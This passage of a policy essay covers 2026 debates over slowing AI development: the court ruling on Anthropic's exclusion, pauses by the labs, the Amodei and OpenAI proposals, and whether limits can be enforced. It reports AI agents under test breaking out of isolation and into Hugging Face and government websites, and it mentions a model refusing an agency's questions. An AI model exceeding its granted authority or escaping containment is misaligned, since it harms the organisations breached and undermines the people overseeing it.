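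Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating mid-operation, and the court found this fear reasonable.

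It is reasonable that an elected government shouldn't have to ask a company's permission during a battle. But plotters also need software that never refuses, and the ruling lets the government treat the possibility of refusal as a security risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that agencies might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. The next company to consider refusing will know the possible consequences, which makes it even more likely that someone will supply the software.

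### From open letters to paused training

Attempts to slow AI development began with public appeals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

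Anthropic had made a firmer commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Five months later, laboratories had a more immediate reason to stop. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the test was meant to isolate them from one another. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, citing Euronews, adds that the companies' agents got into government websites in the United States and Australia.

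None of these agents held a political role, but they exceeded the authority that people had given them, which is what opponents of AI officials fear. A procurement system with access to a government's network might do the same while trying to score bids.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some tests and its riskier training for several weeks. That month, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in a motor race, when every driver slows down behind a safety car. Drivers slow down because the stewards penalise anyone who overtakes. Siegler admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because the laboratories had no formal agreement to slow down.

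On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

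Trump was unwilling to slow down. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports, though he also called for care. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd.

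### What the companies proposed in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted to protect the model from theft and make it behave as intended more reliably. He said no incident had caused the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his argument that six weeks is a lot when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

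Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He asked Congress for a law with five elements, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and its Chinese edition describe:

- Companies would assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and report serious incidents publicly.
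- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block the release of dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in some banks.
- A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one.
- The law would restrict either the computing power that companies may use to improve AI, or the training and use of models above certain levels of ability without suitable safeguards.

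Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Such a wait slows a company more when the new model would have helped it more. Suppose a company needs 150 days to develop its next model with its older AI tools, and keeps using those tools during the wait. The table shows the total development time if the new model cuts the work slightly or by two thirds.

| Time needed with the new model's help | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
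|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 120 days | 123 days | 138 days |
| 50 days | 50 days | 59 days | 110 days |

For example, in the bottom row the company does 60 per cent of the work in the first 90 days, and the new model finishes the other 40 per cent in 20 days. The rule adds little time while AI gives researchers modest help, but more than doubles the time once AI does most of the work. Amodei wants to slow down this second situation, in which models improve their successors with hardly any human involvement. Fourteen days would make little difference in either case.

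A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as developers showed that their safeguards worked. OpenAI worries that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

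Limiting an AI's intelligence requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the *N* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/10 scores 10, and a better model that gives each 1/5 scores 5.

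OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One possible reason is that models split words into different pieces. Suppose two models each give the word "hospital" a probability of 1/9. A model that treats it as one piece scores 9 on that word, while a model that splits it into two pieces, each with a probability of 1/3, scores 3, though it predicted the word no better. Companies could fix this by measuring perplexity per character and using the same secret test text. A harder problem is that a model can become much better at long tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, without predicting text any better. A legal limit on perplexity alone might therefore miss the abilities that caused trouble in July.

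UA.News points out that Amodei's plan relies on the state, whereas OpenAI didn't explain government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Congress may be slow to act on either plan. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

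### Whether anyone can check a pause

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its pause had happened. Nobody outside saw the original date for the training run, and the company alone decides when it is ready to start. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. It believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law, which exists to protect investors, thus gives the public better evidence of the pause than any AI law does.

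The waiting period would be even harder to check. Work on safety is exempt from Anthropic's 14-day rule, and the company itself decides what counts as safety rather than capability work. If engineers use a new model to find errors in their training software, the result may be both safer and more capable.

Inside evaluators are supposed to help with this, but Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies aren't giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also supports compulsory risk reports, but thinks a company could satisfy the rules with a report that reveals little. An evaluator, like the official with the override button in the hospital tender, may have a right but lack the time, access or standing to use it.

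Even a pause that everyone could verify might be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei seems to believe companies can make AI safe in less time, and the choice between their plans depends largely on who is right. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why.

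### Who gains from a limit

Large companies may ask for rules because the rules hurt smaller rivals more. A $5 million audit hardly matters to Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, but it could bankrupt a start-up. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it, which economists call regulatory capture. Critics had more to cite in October 2026, when a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress leaked. One of its main lobbyists then promised changes, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

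UA.News also reports a reply by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public and many voters distrust the industry. Business loses influence over an issue as it becomes politically important. The charge also fits Amodei's present proposal badly in some respects. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they obey the federal rules. He wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators decide where the frontier begins, so start-ups and developers of open models can't tell from his essay whether they would have to comply.

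A company accused of self-interest can still propose a good law. But rules that left governments with only two or three suppliers of AI for political roles would be dangerous whatever the company's motives, because copies of one model tend to obey or refuse the same orders. Legislatures therefore have good reason to help smaller suppliers pay for audits, or to set a high threshold for the rules to apply.

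Every side in the debate over slowing AI development has financial motives, though these don't show whether a slowdown is a good idea. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks a slowdown suits the laboratories, since each more capable model costs far more than the last and investors want a profit. Jensen Huang rejects Amodei and Altman's view that the industry should slow down, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers need.

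Competitors who agree to slow down may also break the laws against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. This risk makes it harder for companies to solve the problem by themselves, because their promises look more like a cartel as they become more binding. A law requiring all of them to wait would avoid this difficulty.

The other common objection is that limits would let China take the lead. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent argued that American laboratories could best defend against Chinese models by staying at the frontier. If they are right that the winner takes everything, even a small delay could be disastrous. Amodei shares the fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI before democracies do, but thinks the United States can slow China in other ways, chiefly by restricting chips. Bessent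 himself told CNBC that China's own chip production was probably many years behind. But China could be far behind in chips without being as far behind in models, and Lifland doesn't think America's lead in AI is nearly long enough to make a slowdown in the United States alone safe.

This objection applies to limits on training the most powerful models. It is a weak objection to rules on domestic roles, because China would gain no military or technical lead if a court in Rotterdam kept its human judges.

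### Which limits changed what people did

A limit may have changed nothing if the people it binds would have behaved the same way without it.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Evidence of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Courts and data-protection authorities | Rulings against Uber and on credit scores |
| AI Act, Article 5 | National authorities, with fines | Hard to see, because the ban is mostly preventive |
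| AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody until December 2027 | None expected yet |
| Biden–Xi statement | Nobody | None visible |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | Anthropic, by refusing to supply | A change of supplier, and perhaps stricter terms for OpenAI |
| 2023 pause letter | Nobody | None at the major laboratories |
| Company pauses in 2026 | Each company | Weeks of delayed training |
| White House accord | Nobody | Too recent to judge |

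The company pauses required the greatest sacrifice, so they are the best evidence that AI developers can hold back. They don't show that the letters worked, because OpenAI didn't pause when more than 30,000 people asked it to in 2023, but did after its agents had broken into another company. Like the biologists before Asilomar, the laboratories stopped briefly, when their closest rivals were worried about the same danger. Anthropic also kept releasing new models in September and November, so it lost some speed but gave up very little of what it had to sell.

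The Biden–Xi statement is harder to judge. Neither government had announced a plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so perhaps neither gave anything up. The statement would matter in a later crisis, if an official who opposed automation could cite the president's own words.

Article 22 may be the most useful model for political roles because the people it protects can enforce it. Someone refused or dismissed by a machine knows about the decision, has a reason to complain, and can go to a court that the machine's owner doesn't control. This works less well for people who can't afford a lawyer or don't know that software made the decision, as was true of many victims of Robodebt. Promises about military AI can't be enforced this way, because the people in a targeted building can't ask a court to examine how long the commander spent on the file.
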